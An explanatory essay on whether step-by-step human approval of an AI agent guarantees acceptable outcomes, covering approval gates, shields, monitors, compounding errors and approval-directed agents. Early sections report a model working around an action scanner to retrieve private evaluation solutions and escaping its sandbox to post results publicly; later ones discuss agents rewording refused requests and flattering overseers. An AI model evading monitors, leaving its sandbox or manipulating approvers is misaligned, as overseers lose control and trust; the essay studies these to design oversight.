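# Can approving every step of an AI agent's work guarantee an acceptable outcome?

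## Steps, trajectories and the three uses of human approval

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions. It runs a command, reads a file or sends a message, then uses the result to choose its next action. A long task can take hundreds of actions. One common way to keep control of the work is to judge actions individually, either by approving each one before it takes effect or by rating actions while a developer trains the agent. But people who hand over a task care about what the whole sequence does, and it is not obvious that they would approve of the sequence just because each action in it was approved.

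OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the internal use of a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. In one scenario, the model noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to recover them from the machinery that ran the evaluation. An automated check on a single action blocked the attempt. The model then worked around the check and kept pursuing the same unacceptable result through steps that could each look acceptable. Because of incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It later restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

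The lesson is limited because the check was a scanner, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows that a human approver would have allowed the same steps. A person watching when the model first tried to get other systems' private answers might well have refused. The model also wrote, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out what to do), that it was taking these steps to get around the scanner, so anyone reading along would have known. Less importantly, the claim that each step could look acceptable is OpenAI's own interpretation of the episode, and the company does not report asking anyone to judge the steps one by one.

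In another incident from the same post, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from acting outside, and then published the results on GitHub, a public code site, following the benchmark's instructions. The upload by itself broke an explicit instruction, so a person approving each action could have caught it. The case of the private solutions is harder because no single action in it has to stand out.

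### Agents, steps and trajectories

A step is one action of an agent, but the boundary between actions has to be defined. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about a training method of the same name, places it at the next reward or the next response from the environment that the agent could take into account. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, websites and people who answer its emails. On this definition, an agent that writes forty commands into a script and runs it in one go has taken one step. If it runs the commands one at a time and reads the output of each, it has taken forty.

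Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a chain of steps is usually harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because the agent can branch at every response, though they add that a very long or consequential single step is also very hard to evaluate. In deployed systems, where one step ends and the next begins is partly a convention. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes rules that apply to an agent's whole path, lets the implementer decide what counts as a step. Two companies that both have people approve every step may therefore be asking them to approve quite different things.

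The trajectory is the whole sequence, from the start of a task to its end. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on predicting when agents cross into unsafe behaviour, writes the record of one as

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

where a_t is the action at step t, o_t is what the agent observes in reply, and T is the number of steps. In that paper's experiments T typically ran from 2 to 25, a long way short of the runs of hours, days or weeks that OpenAI has in mind. A record like this holds what the agent saw, which can be less than what happened. If the agent deletes a file that a colleague needed, the colleague's trouble is part of the trajectory in the full sense even if no trace of it reaches the log.

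A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its action in each situation; in current systems a trained neural network plays this part. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing during training, and reinforcement learning is the kind of training that adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. Ordinarily the target takes in more than the present step. At step i the policy should choose the action that makes

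r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + …

as large as possible on average, where r_i is the reward at step i and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and some action earns nothing now but sets up a reward of 3 two steps later. It is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, and it beats a rival action that earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards. So training of this kind can reinforce a step for what it makes possible later, whether or not the person who scored the step had any idea of it.

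The overseer is whoever judges the agent's steps. This may be an individual, a group, or people with AI tools to help them.

### What a "yes" does

Approval can serve three different purposes, which people often conflate when discussing human oversight. Suppose a woman is having her kitchen redone and, when asked whether the old wall cupboard should come down, says yes.

Approval can work as a gate, which allows or blocks one action at a time. Suppose the builder has agreed to touch nothing without asking. He has his own plan, and when he reaches the cupboard, he asks his client whether he can take it down. If she says yes, he can take that one action, but her answer doesn't change why he wants the cupboard down or what he will ask for next. If she says no, he can look for another way to achieve the same goal.

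Software gates seldom require a person to approve every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in three stages: deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules permit low-risk ones, and a human decides about the rest. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers five levels of permission along these lines, from asking about everything dangerous to having no gates. Human approval can also be recorded, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that a later rule can then verify that the approval took place. Such a rule can't verify that the person understood the request.

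OpenAI's scanner was an automated gate. As is typical of gates, it blocked an action without changing what the agent was trying to do.

Suppose a builder with no plan takes on the same kitchen. At every moment he considers what he could do next, estimates how highly the owner would rate each option, and does the one he expects her to rate highest. He takes down the cupboard because he expects her to approve, and she doesn't have to be in the house. Her expected approval guides his choice of action from the start, whereas the gate could only allow or block what he had already decided to do. AI researchers call a system that works this way an approval-directed agent.

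Approval can also serve as a training signal, which is how MONA uses it. Suppose the man in the kitchen is an apprentice on a practice job, and the owner is marking his work. If she approves of his taking down a cupboard, he becomes a little more likely to take down a similar one in the next kitchen, where nobody is watching. Her approval doesn't authorize the step, since the cupboard may already be on the floor when she gives it, and he didn't consult it when he chose. Because nobody is waiting for the rating, the judging can be slow and expensive. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets, tournaments and entire research projects as ways to arrive at one.

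The three uses differ most clearly when the owner approves something by mistake. Suppose the cupboard hid a gas pipe she didn't know about. If her approval serves as a gate, one dangerous action goes through. If the builder chooses each step by predicting her approval, her blind spot affects the whole job, because he favours anything that looks better to her than it is. If her approval is used for training, the mistake is repeated in every later kitchen. Developers can combine the uses, for instance by training an agent on people's ratings and then adding approval gates when it is at work, but a good record in one role is little evidence about the others. An owner who marks apprentices' work carefully, with the drawings in front of her, may still approve things without checking when a builder rings her at the office.

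### What a guarantee could promise

The strictest guarantee would be that no unacceptable trajectory ever occurs. Checks on single steps can provide this when the thing to rule out is itself a single step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, gives "never execute unapproved code" as an example of a hard constraint that must hold at every step. If a gate blocks all unapproved code, the constraint holds for the whole trajectory too. But this covers only harms that somebody can write down as a forbidden action. According to the same survey, the unit of harm in high-risk fields is typically a whole episode, such as a completed workflow or a clinical recommendation, and agents on long tasks can appear safe on average while still producing rare but catastrophic chains of steps.

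A weaker promise puts a number on the risk. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for deciding which agent runs to accept, gives every step a risk score and merges the scores into one for the trajectory by a formula known as a noisy-or. In its plainest form this is

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T)

where s_t is the score of step t. One risky step pushes the total up, and so does a large number of slightly risky ones: a hundred steps that score 0.01 each come to about 0.63. The user names an acceptable level of risk, α, and the method sets its threshold for accepting a run with the help of earlier runs whose failures an audit has labelled. The steps inside a run may depend on each other in complicated ways, since the calibration works across whole runs.

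This gives the user a limit on the average loss, and a run adds to that loss only if the system accepts it and it fails. With α at 0.05, a system that accepts one run in ten would stay within the limit even if half of the accepted runs failed. The average is least informative about an agent that finds a new way around a check, as OpenAI's model did, because such a run may not resemble any in the audited sample.

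An even weaker promise is to remove an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues claim that, under MONA, reinforcement learning no longer encourages multi-step schemes for getting reward the agent should not get. They explicitly do not guarantee that the agent will be free of such schemes. A model might still pursue one for other reasons, for example because its developers gave it a "character" that leads it there. Similarly, a shop that stops paying commission removes one reason for its staff to oversell, but some may do so anyway, and no one can tell from the new pay scheme how many will.

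A gate can in principle support the strictest of these promises for the actions it can detect, but approval used as a training signal cannot. Training changes what an agent tends to do without blocking any action.

### Acceptable at the time, or acceptable on seeing the whole

The owner sincerely approved taking down the cupboard, and it was acceptable by her view at the time, though it would not have been had she known about the pipe. If we measure acceptability by her view at the time, it is almost trivial to guarantee that each approved step is acceptable, because approving a step means finding it acceptable. Such a guarantee is worth little, and it doesn't extend to the whole job, because she might agree to forty reasonable extras that add up to a bill she would never have agreed to.

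The more demanding standard is the view the overseer would hold if they saw the entire trajectory and what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar standard in their definition of reward hacking, which is when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want "if they understood". By this standard, approval of a step is only evidence that the step is acceptable, because an overseer can approve a step that belongs to a bad trajectory or reject one that belongs to a good trajectory. When the Go program AlphaGo played the grandmaster Lee Sedol, top players at first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. A strict overseer approving each move could easily have rejected that one and lost its benefit.

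The demanding standard also gives meaning to the idea of a trajectory-level failure, in which each step looks acceptable when judged alone but the whole is unacceptable. *SafetyDrift* defines this failure formally. Let safe(a_t | context_t) be the verdict on action a_t given its immediate context. The failure occurs when that verdict is "true" for every t but the trace τ violates a safety property. In the paper's example, an agent reads an internal document and then sends an email. Both actions are ordinary, but if the document contained credentials, together they can leak them.

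The approver's decision depends heavily on what context_t includes. An approver who sees only the email has little reason to object to it, but one who also sees that the agent read a file of credentials two steps earlier has more reason to refuse. Refusing the email would prevent the whole failure.

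## When acceptable steps add up to an acceptable whole

### Two runs made entirely of permitted steps

Suppose a company lets an agent buy office equipment under two rules: no purchase may cost more than $500, and the budget for the quarter is $10,000. The agent makes 40 purchases of $450 each. Each is under the $500 limit, but together they cost $18,000. The 23rd purchase breaks the budget, taking the total from $9,900 to $10,350, but it looks the same as the 22 before it. An approver who sees only the current purchase can't tell which one to refuse.

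*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a paper on agents that comply at every step and still break a policy, gives a smaller example in which three $90 purchases each stay under a $100 limit but together exceed a $250 daily cap. The paper cites the financial regulations on transaction structuring as a precedent. They define the offence over a series of related transactions.

For purchases, the remedy is to keep a running total. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, adds each new request to what the agent has already spent that day and blocks the request if the sum exceeds the daily budget. But some designs leave this out. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegating tasks between agents, the budget limits only a single authorization, and tracking cumulative spending is left to the software that runs the agents. A company that mistook this limit for a quarterly budget could end up with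 the $18,000 bill.

A running total also works only when the quantity that matters is a sum. *Compositional Policy Violations* describes a loan application in which the income, the amount requested and the debt-to-income ratio each pass their own check. But the credit-risk score that combines them is over the threshold for referral, and no component calculates that score.

In the second example, no quantity accumulates from step to step. An agent preparing a report for a sales team reads the customer records, creates a shared folder for its working files (which include an extract from the records), and invites a contractor to the folder to check the charts. The agent has permission for each of these acts, but together they give an outsider access to customer records.

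Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognize only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to the files it depends on. A transfer to a prohibited recipient is a local violation, which a reviewer can recognize from the request alone. When the agent writes a new file, their monitor records everything the agent read to produce it as a possible ancestor, whether or not the agent copied anything. A reviewer asked to approve the contractor's invitation would then see that the folder holds a descendant of the customer records.

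The record may have to cover several agents. If one agent reads the records and another sends the invitation, neither agent's own history shows the whole export. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore proposes a shared ledger. It tracks the most sensitive data any agent has accessed during a task and which sides of an information barrier each agent has seen.

As with the leaked credentials in *SafetyDrift*, a single refusal at the right moment would have been enough in both examples. The approver needs to know the total for the purchases and, for the records, what a file was derived from. A general answer also covers both examples.

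### A condition that carries over from step to step

A situation has a safe continuation if the remaining steps can be chosen so that things stay acceptable to the end, however the environment responds. A situation that is already unacceptable has none. Suppose the overseer follows one rule: approve a step only if every situation it could lead to still has a safe continuation.

If the starting situation has a safe continuation and the overseer follows this rule without mistakes, the run never becomes unacceptable. The proof is by induction, which means showing that a claim holds at the start and that whenever it holds, it still holds one step later.

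By assumption, there is a safe continuation at the start. Suppose there is still one after t steps. The overseer can then approve at least the first step of that continuation, so she never has to refuse every step. Her rule ensures that any step she approves leads to a situation with a safe continuation, so there is also one after t + 1 steps, and therefore after any number of steps. The run never reaches an unacceptable situation, because such a situation has no safe continuation.

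In mathematics, an invariant is a property that holds at the start and remains true after every step. In control theory, a viability kernel is the set of situations from which a system can stay within its limits. The overseer's rule amounts to keeping the run inside that set.

The rule is stricter than it may sound, because "acceptable so far" is not an invariant. Suppose the company drops the $500 limit, keeps the $10,000 budget, and lets the agent buy an $8,000 machine under a contract that requires the company to pay $3,000 for installation next month. A check of the running total would allow the purchase, since $8,000 is under budget. But after the purchase, the company must break either the budget or the contract, so the overseer has to refuse the purchase itself.

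In the original example, the two tests give the same result because the agent can always stop buying, so any total up to $10,000 has a safe continuation. The overseer has to look ahead when earlier steps create obligations or when stopping is itself harmful.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built this rule into software in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield restricts what a learning agent can do, both while it learns and afterwards, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned.

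A designer writes down what must never happen, in a formal language that a computer can check. She also supplies a coarse model of the environment, which must include everything the real environment might do and may include more. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes a move and the system responds with an action. The system wins if it never enters a forbidden state. The algorithm finds every position from which the system can guarantee a win, and these are the situations with a safe continuation. When the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these positions. It can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

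One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. To reduce wear on the valve, the controller has to leave it in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

An approver who checked only the current water level would see no problem with opening the valve at 96 litres. But the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres and make the tank overflow. The shield therefore prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres. When the water gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level is back to 4 litres, because closing it means three seconds without inflow. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before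 anything abnormal happens.

The shield provably always leaves the agent at least one action and keeps the system within its specification unless the environment does something the model ruled out. It is also provably no stricter than necessary. It blocks an action only if the action would create a real chance of a violation in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far.

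A shield is hard to build for office work because it needs a model of how people will respond to the agent's actions. For the tank, the game combining the rules and water levels had 602 states. Nobody has a comparable model of how colleagues answer emails or how a contractor uses a folder. If the model leaves out a response that later occurs, the guarantee no longer holds from that point. A model that allows for every conceivable response avoids this problem, but then very few actions are certain to leave a safe way to continue, so the shield blocks most of the work.

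A human approver in this position has to guess whether a safe continuation exists, and her rule doesn't cover cases where she can't tell. Hossain and colleagues give their monitor a separate verdict, "unknown", for cases where its record of earlier events is incomplete. In the cautious setting they tested, the monitor blocks those cases along with clear violations. Using it as a gate cut the share of tests in which one agent carried out an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. A shield with a correct model would have prevented all the unsafe effects.

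### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step, remembers earlier steps and can halt the program before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way, and so does a simple approval gate that keeps a log.

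Schneider answers that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Formally, any violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point in a run, and nothing later in the run can repair it. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second when the program reads a file, and after that it halts the program at any attempt to send a message. A similar monitor would have stopped the export of the customer records at the invitation.

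A requirement that something good eventually happens is different because the monitor never has grounds to halt. For example, a seller may be required to eventually provide a service to a customer who has paid. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still deliver at the next step, so no beginning of a run proves that the requirement has failed. Schneider shows that a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver once the customer has paid, but the seller can still do nothing.

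The induction has the same limit, because an agent can go on forever without doing the work even if the work can still be completed after every step.

A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since missing the deadline is a definite bad event, but this doesn't always help. If the rule is that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, the monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the rule measures the wait in program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit, which satisfies the rule as worded, but the user still doesn't get the resource.

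Unlike the shield, Schneider's monitor can work without a forecast where halting is itself acceptable, because a safe continuation is then always available. Halting isn't always acceptable. If the software driving a car halts, the car keeps moving, and if an approver stops an agent halfway through moving a database, the company may be left with two broken copies. Unless an overseer could tolerate the run ending at any moment, she has to look ahead or be able to act herself as well as refuse. A monitor that can insert its own actions as well as suppress the program's can enforce some requirements that go beyond safety properties.

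Approving each step also can't enforce rules whose violations don't appear in a single run. Suppose an agent posts a routine status message at nine o'clock if a confidential file says one thing and at ten if it says another. Anyone who knows the arrangement can tell what the file says from the time of the post, but one day's log shows a harmless message. To detect the leak, a reviewer would have to compare the run with what the agent would have done had the file been different. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids runs in which nothing leaks.

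A monitor with no memory can enforce little more than bans on kinds of action, such as running unapproved code. To protect the customer records without knowing what the agent has read, the approver would have to forbid either all reading of the records or all invitations to outsiders. In the budget example, suppose she knows that there will be at most 40 purchases but keeps no total. She can guarantee the $10,000 budget only by lowering the limit on each purchase from $500 to $250. If she doesn't know how many purchases there will be, no limit above zero is low enough. So she can have a guarantee without memory, but only by refusing a lot of harmless work.

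Schneider's positive result also requires that the monitor receive every relevant step and that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor. The rule about sending messages works only if "send" covers every way the program could get a message out, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. OpenAI's model found a gap of this kind when it worked around the scanner.

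### How small errors add up

So far the overseer has made no mistakes. Let p be the chance that any given step is harmful and that she approves it anyway, and assume that the steps are independent, so that what happens at one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all T steps go well is then (1 − p)^T, and the noisy-or formula from *ToolChain-CRC*, with p as the score of every step, gives the chance that the run fails:

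1 − (1 − p)^T

| Chance p that a step is harmful and approved | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Most people would probably consider an overseer careful if she let through one harmful step in every 100 steps, but over 500 steps she is almost certain to let through at least one. To keep the chance of that below 1%, she can let through no more than about one harmful step in every 50,000 steps.

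That figure is easier to reach than it looks, because p is the rate at which the agent proposes something harmful multiplied by the rate at which the overseer misses it. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and she misses 2% of those, p is 1 in 50,000. But 2% is a demanding standard. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants approved 24% of unsafe requests even with the best of four interfaces. At that rate, harmful proposals would have to be rarer than about 1 in 12,000 to keep p below 1 in 50,000.

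Real errors are seldom independent, so the formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose p is 1% and each run has 100 steps. If the overseer's mistakes all fall in the same runs, perhaps because she sometimes misunderstands the whole task and then approves every step, only one run in 100 fails, though it fails badly. If no run contains more than one mistake, every run contains exactly one and fails.

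If an overseer has a probability p of error at each of T steps, the chance that the run fails is between p and T × p. The upper limit holds even if the errors are not independent. An overseer whose true error rate is 1 in 50,000 at every step therefore keeps the chance of failure over 500 steps at or below 1%.

The more serious problem is that p depends on the agent as well as the overseer. Any estimate of p comes from steps that a particular agent proposed, and a different agent may propose different ones. Suppose an approver catches 80% of harmful requests. If an agent rewords each refused request and she judges every version independently, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

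An agent that can predict her judgement doesn't need to retry. Suppose one option in 1,000 is harmful but looks fine to her. If the agent considers 1,000 independent options before each step, there is a 63% chance each time that at least one is harmful in this way. Whether the agent picks it depends on what the agent is selecting for. It could do so without trying to deceive anyone, just as the builder who worked by predicting the owner's approval favoured whatever she overrated.

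The formula also counts only harm that can be attributed to a single step. An approver who applied the $500 limit to all 40 purchases made no mistakes under that rule, so her p is zero. The formula therefore gives a zero chance of failure, even though the company is $8,000 over budget.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

An early mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of this, the damage from small errors can grow with the square of the task's length in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's choices.

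A system that learns to drive by copying a careful driver has many examples from the middle of the road but none from the verge, where the careful driver never went. Once it drifts onto the verge, it may keep making mistakes until the end of the run.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

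J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal reasoning. With probability ε the learner makes its first mistake at step 1, which can spoil all T steps. With probability ε(1 − ε) it makes its first mistake at step 2, which can spoil the remaining T − 1, and so on. The sum of these terms is never more than T²ε.

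In the earlier example of 500 steps and an error rate of 1 in 50,000, the expected number of bad steps is 0.01 if each mistake spoils only its own step. It rises to about 2.5, or 250 times as many, if each mistake spoils the rest of the run, and the formal bound allows up to 5. The chance that the run contains any mistake is about 1% in both cases, but in the second case a run that goes wrong stays wrong for 250 steps on average.

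When mistakes are recoverable, the bound on the extra cost no longer grows with T². Suppose that if the expert takes over right after a wrong action, that action adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the run. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most u × T × ε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is.

This version of the result requires the error rate to be measured in the situations the learner gets into. The training method DAgger is designed to lower that rate. It lets the learner run, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, and trains the learner on the answers. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, a learner that can query the expert does no better than one that only copies the expert.

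These theorems are about systems that copy an expert, whereas an overseer judges each step as it comes. Still, any estimate of her error rate has to come from some set of steps, most likely ordinary ones. If she approves a bad change to a server and the agent spends the next hour dealing with error messages that neither of them has seen before, there is little reason to expect her error rate to stay the same. It also matters whether a mistaken step can be undone, because that largely determines whether one error wastes a few minutes or the rest of the run.

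### When every step is an improvement

The induction required the overseer to look ahead to the end of the run. Comparing only the present situation with the next one would be much easier. Suppose she approves a step only when she prefers the situation it leads to over the present one, and her comparisons are always correct. If her preferences are also transitive, meaning that whenever she prefers B to A and C to B, she also prefers C to A, then the run can't end in a worse situation than it started in. The situation after one step is better than the start, the situation after two steps is better than that and therefore better than the start, and so on for every further step. Paul Christiano makes a related claim about a coherent overseer in his case for approval-directed agents.

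This is a real guarantee, but most of the difficulty is in comparing the situations correctly. The owner who approved taking down the kitchen cupboard didn't know about the gas pipe, so she wasn't comparing the situations she thought she was. Judging each situation just as it stands is also a problem, because a kitchen with half its cupboards gone is worse than the old kitchen, and an owner who insisted on improvement at every step would never get a new one. She has to consider what the half-finished kitchen will become, which again requires forecasting.

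Chance weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the overseer cares only about expected value, and the agent offers her a series of gambles, each with a 90% chance of doubling what she has and a 10% chance of losing all of it. Each gamble multiplies the expected value by 1.8, so she is right by her own standard to approve every one. After 20 gambles, the chance that she has anything left is 12%. Her approvals guarantee only that the average over all possible outcomes won't fall below where she started, and she will get just one of those outcomes.

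Preferences may also fail to be transitive. Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) imagines a man attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, numbered from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may go up by one and receive $10,000 (the figure in The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do*, 2009). Every increase looks worth taking, yet at the top he has $10 million and excruciating pain, and he would rather be back at 0 without the money. His preferences are circular, so a thousand approvals, each matching his preferences, leave him worse off in his own view than when he started. Quinn thought that most people are in this position in some part of their lives. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes examples, including the dieter for whom one more bite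 never makes a visible difference.

One can object that the pain must increase somewhere between 0 and 1,000, so at least some of the man's choices were mistakes too small for him to notice. On that view, his preferences are consistent, but his small errors add up. An overseer has the same problem either way. If an agent asks for slightly wider access to private files every day, and no single extension seems to matter, comparing one day's access with the next gives the overseer no reason to refuse. Quinn's answer was that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point and hold to it. For an overseer, this means setting a limit on the total in advance and refusing to reconsider it one increment at a time.

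With several overseers, the circle can appear even if each of them is consistent. Suppose three department heads share an agent, and each cares only about how many hours of help their own team gets per week. The agent proposes new schedules, and a majority is enough to approve one.

| Schedule | Team A | Team B | Team C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| First change | 11 | 11 | 0 | A and B |
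| Second change | 12 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| Third change | 0 | 1 | 2 | B and C |

Every vote is correct from the point of view of those who cast it, but after three votes all three teams are worse off than at the start.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how general this is. The options in his model are points in a space with several dimensions, such as hours for each team, and each voter prefers points closer to their favourite. According to *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online explainer of the paper, all the options belong to a single cycle unless there is an equilibrium, an option that no majority would leave for another. With several dimensions, an equilibrium requires the voters' favourites to balance in a way that would normally happen only by coincidence.

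McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, later relaxed the assumptions and proved that a chain of majority votes generally leads from almost any point to almost any other. Each voter's preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes in an option don't cause jumps in how much the voter likes it, and no two voters may have the same preferences, even within a small region. Whoever chooses the sequence of votes can then reach virtually any result, including, as McKelvey notes, options that are worse for everybody than some alternative.

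Majority votes can go round in circles here only because the options differ in several dimensions. If the only question is how much to spend, and each voter has a favourite amount and dislikes other amounts more the further they are from it, this can't happen with an odd number of voters.

An agent that decides which steps to put before a committee sets the committee's agenda. The theorem shows that a path exists, but not that an agent would look for it or find it. It also assumes that each voter considers only the two options in the current vote. If the head of team A saw the third schedule coming, she would vote against the first. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, argue that the power to set the agenda has significant limits in practice, because it is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre of the voters' preferences than away from it. They conclude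 that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

Requiring unanimity fully restores the protection if every overseer has transitive preferences and judges correctly. Since each step needs every overseer's consent, none can end up with an outcome she considers worse than the start. The head of team C would have blocked the first change, which took away all ten of her team's hours. But any overseer could also block a change that helped the other two teams a great deal and took a few minutes from her own.

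## Agents that choose each action by predicted approval

The builder who did whatever he expected the owner to rate highest was acting as an approval-directed agent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this design in his December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*.

Christiano imagines an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate that action if he thought about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

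a_t = argmax_a E[approval_t(a)]

Here approval_t(a) is the rating Hugh would give action a at step t, E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure about, and argmax_a picks the action with the highest average. Suppose a server is running out of space. Arthur expects Hugh to rate deleting old backups 0.3, compressing the logs 0.7 and asking him what to do 0.6, so it compresses the logs.

The formula has no term for later rewards, unlike the sum that ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize. Arthur doesn't compress the logs to get better ratings tomorrow. The future counts only to the extent that Hugh considers it when he rates today's action. Farquhar and colleagues drew on this idea for the non-myopic approval in MONA.

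Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself. If Arthur had a system that could assign a probability to any English sentence, it could use that system to predict how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Every small decision could then be based on more thought than any real approver has time for, but nobody would be checking whether the predictions were right.

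### Learning approval from examples

In a harder case, the programmers can't describe Hugh's approval in words and have to convey it through examples. Christiano's procedure for this in *Approval directed agents* is a loop:

1. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two things: what it will observe at each step, and what rating each possible action has at each step.
2. At step T, it takes the action with the highest expected rating for that step.
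3. It moves on to step T + 1 and records what it observes.
4. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any step, including actions that Arthur considered but didn't take.
5. Arthur updates its model and starts again.

Eventually Arthur learns that "approval" means whatever Hugh later enters. An agent that maximized its reward would then have a reason to influence Hugh. Christiano claims that Arthur would have no such reason, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Arthur can write an honest report or a flattering one, and the flattering one would put Hugh in a generous mood.

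| | Rating of the honest report | Rating of the flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh in his usual mood | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hugh after flattery | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A reward maximizer would get 0.6 for honesty and 0.7 for flattery, so it flatters. Arthur instead compares how Hugh would rate the two reports in the same mood. Hugh rates the honest report 0.1 higher in either mood, so Arthur writes it. This works only because Hugh also rates actions that Arthur didn't take.

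The protection fails if the influence changes which action Hugh prefers. Suppose that after the flattery he would give the honest report 0.1 and the flattering one 0.9. If Arthur thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that this altered Hugh will do the rating, flattery has the higher expected rating. Choosing flattery then brings about the change that Arthur predicted. Christiano describes a related danger, in which Arthur starts acting on the ratings it expects an outsider to enter, and this lets the outsider gain access to the ratings. He writes that he wouldn't want to use this version where the stakes are high.

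### What the design is meant to gain

Arthur takes an action only if the action looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions. If Arthur plays chess this way, it makes moves that Hugh thinks are good and would probably never play anything like AlphaGo's 37th move. Christiano proposes having Hugh rate smaller decisions instead, such as which line of play to examine next. This system could play much better than Hugh if well-judged small decisions add up to good play.

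In return, Christiano expects mistakes in the setup to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and gives superficial ratings, Arthur will do listless work, and Hugh will soon notice. But an agent that pursues a wrongly specified goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction.

This is plausible if the overseer's carelessness shows in poor work. It is less reassuring if the work looks excellent at a glance, because Arthur then favours actions that Hugh would have rejected had he looked more closely. Christiano makes an exception for cases where Hugh approves of concealing the mistake, but if Hugh checks only superficially, he might approve an action without realizing that it conceals one.

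The design also fixes few decisions in advance. Its builders don't have to specify what a good future looks like, and Arthur can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh approves. In *Abstract approval-direction*, another Arbital essay, Christiano considers an agent that is told to shut down but believes it could serve its user better by staying on. The agent shuts down if the user would rate that action higher.

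On Arbital, Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with two similar designs, systems that do what the user would tell them to do and systems that infer what the user would prefer them to do in the short term. He called all three "act-based agents". They have only as much foresight as the user, but he thinks they are robust because even a very rough model of people is enough to predict that a user won't approve of being killed.

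Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. A system might learn the general rule that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, get their idea of utility slightly wrong, and rate a terrible, irreversible action as best. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would approve, and that the error shouldn't be hard to notice. In a comment on the same page, Ryan Carey accepts this reply for actions people ordinarily take, but expects an optimizing system to find extreme actions outside that range.

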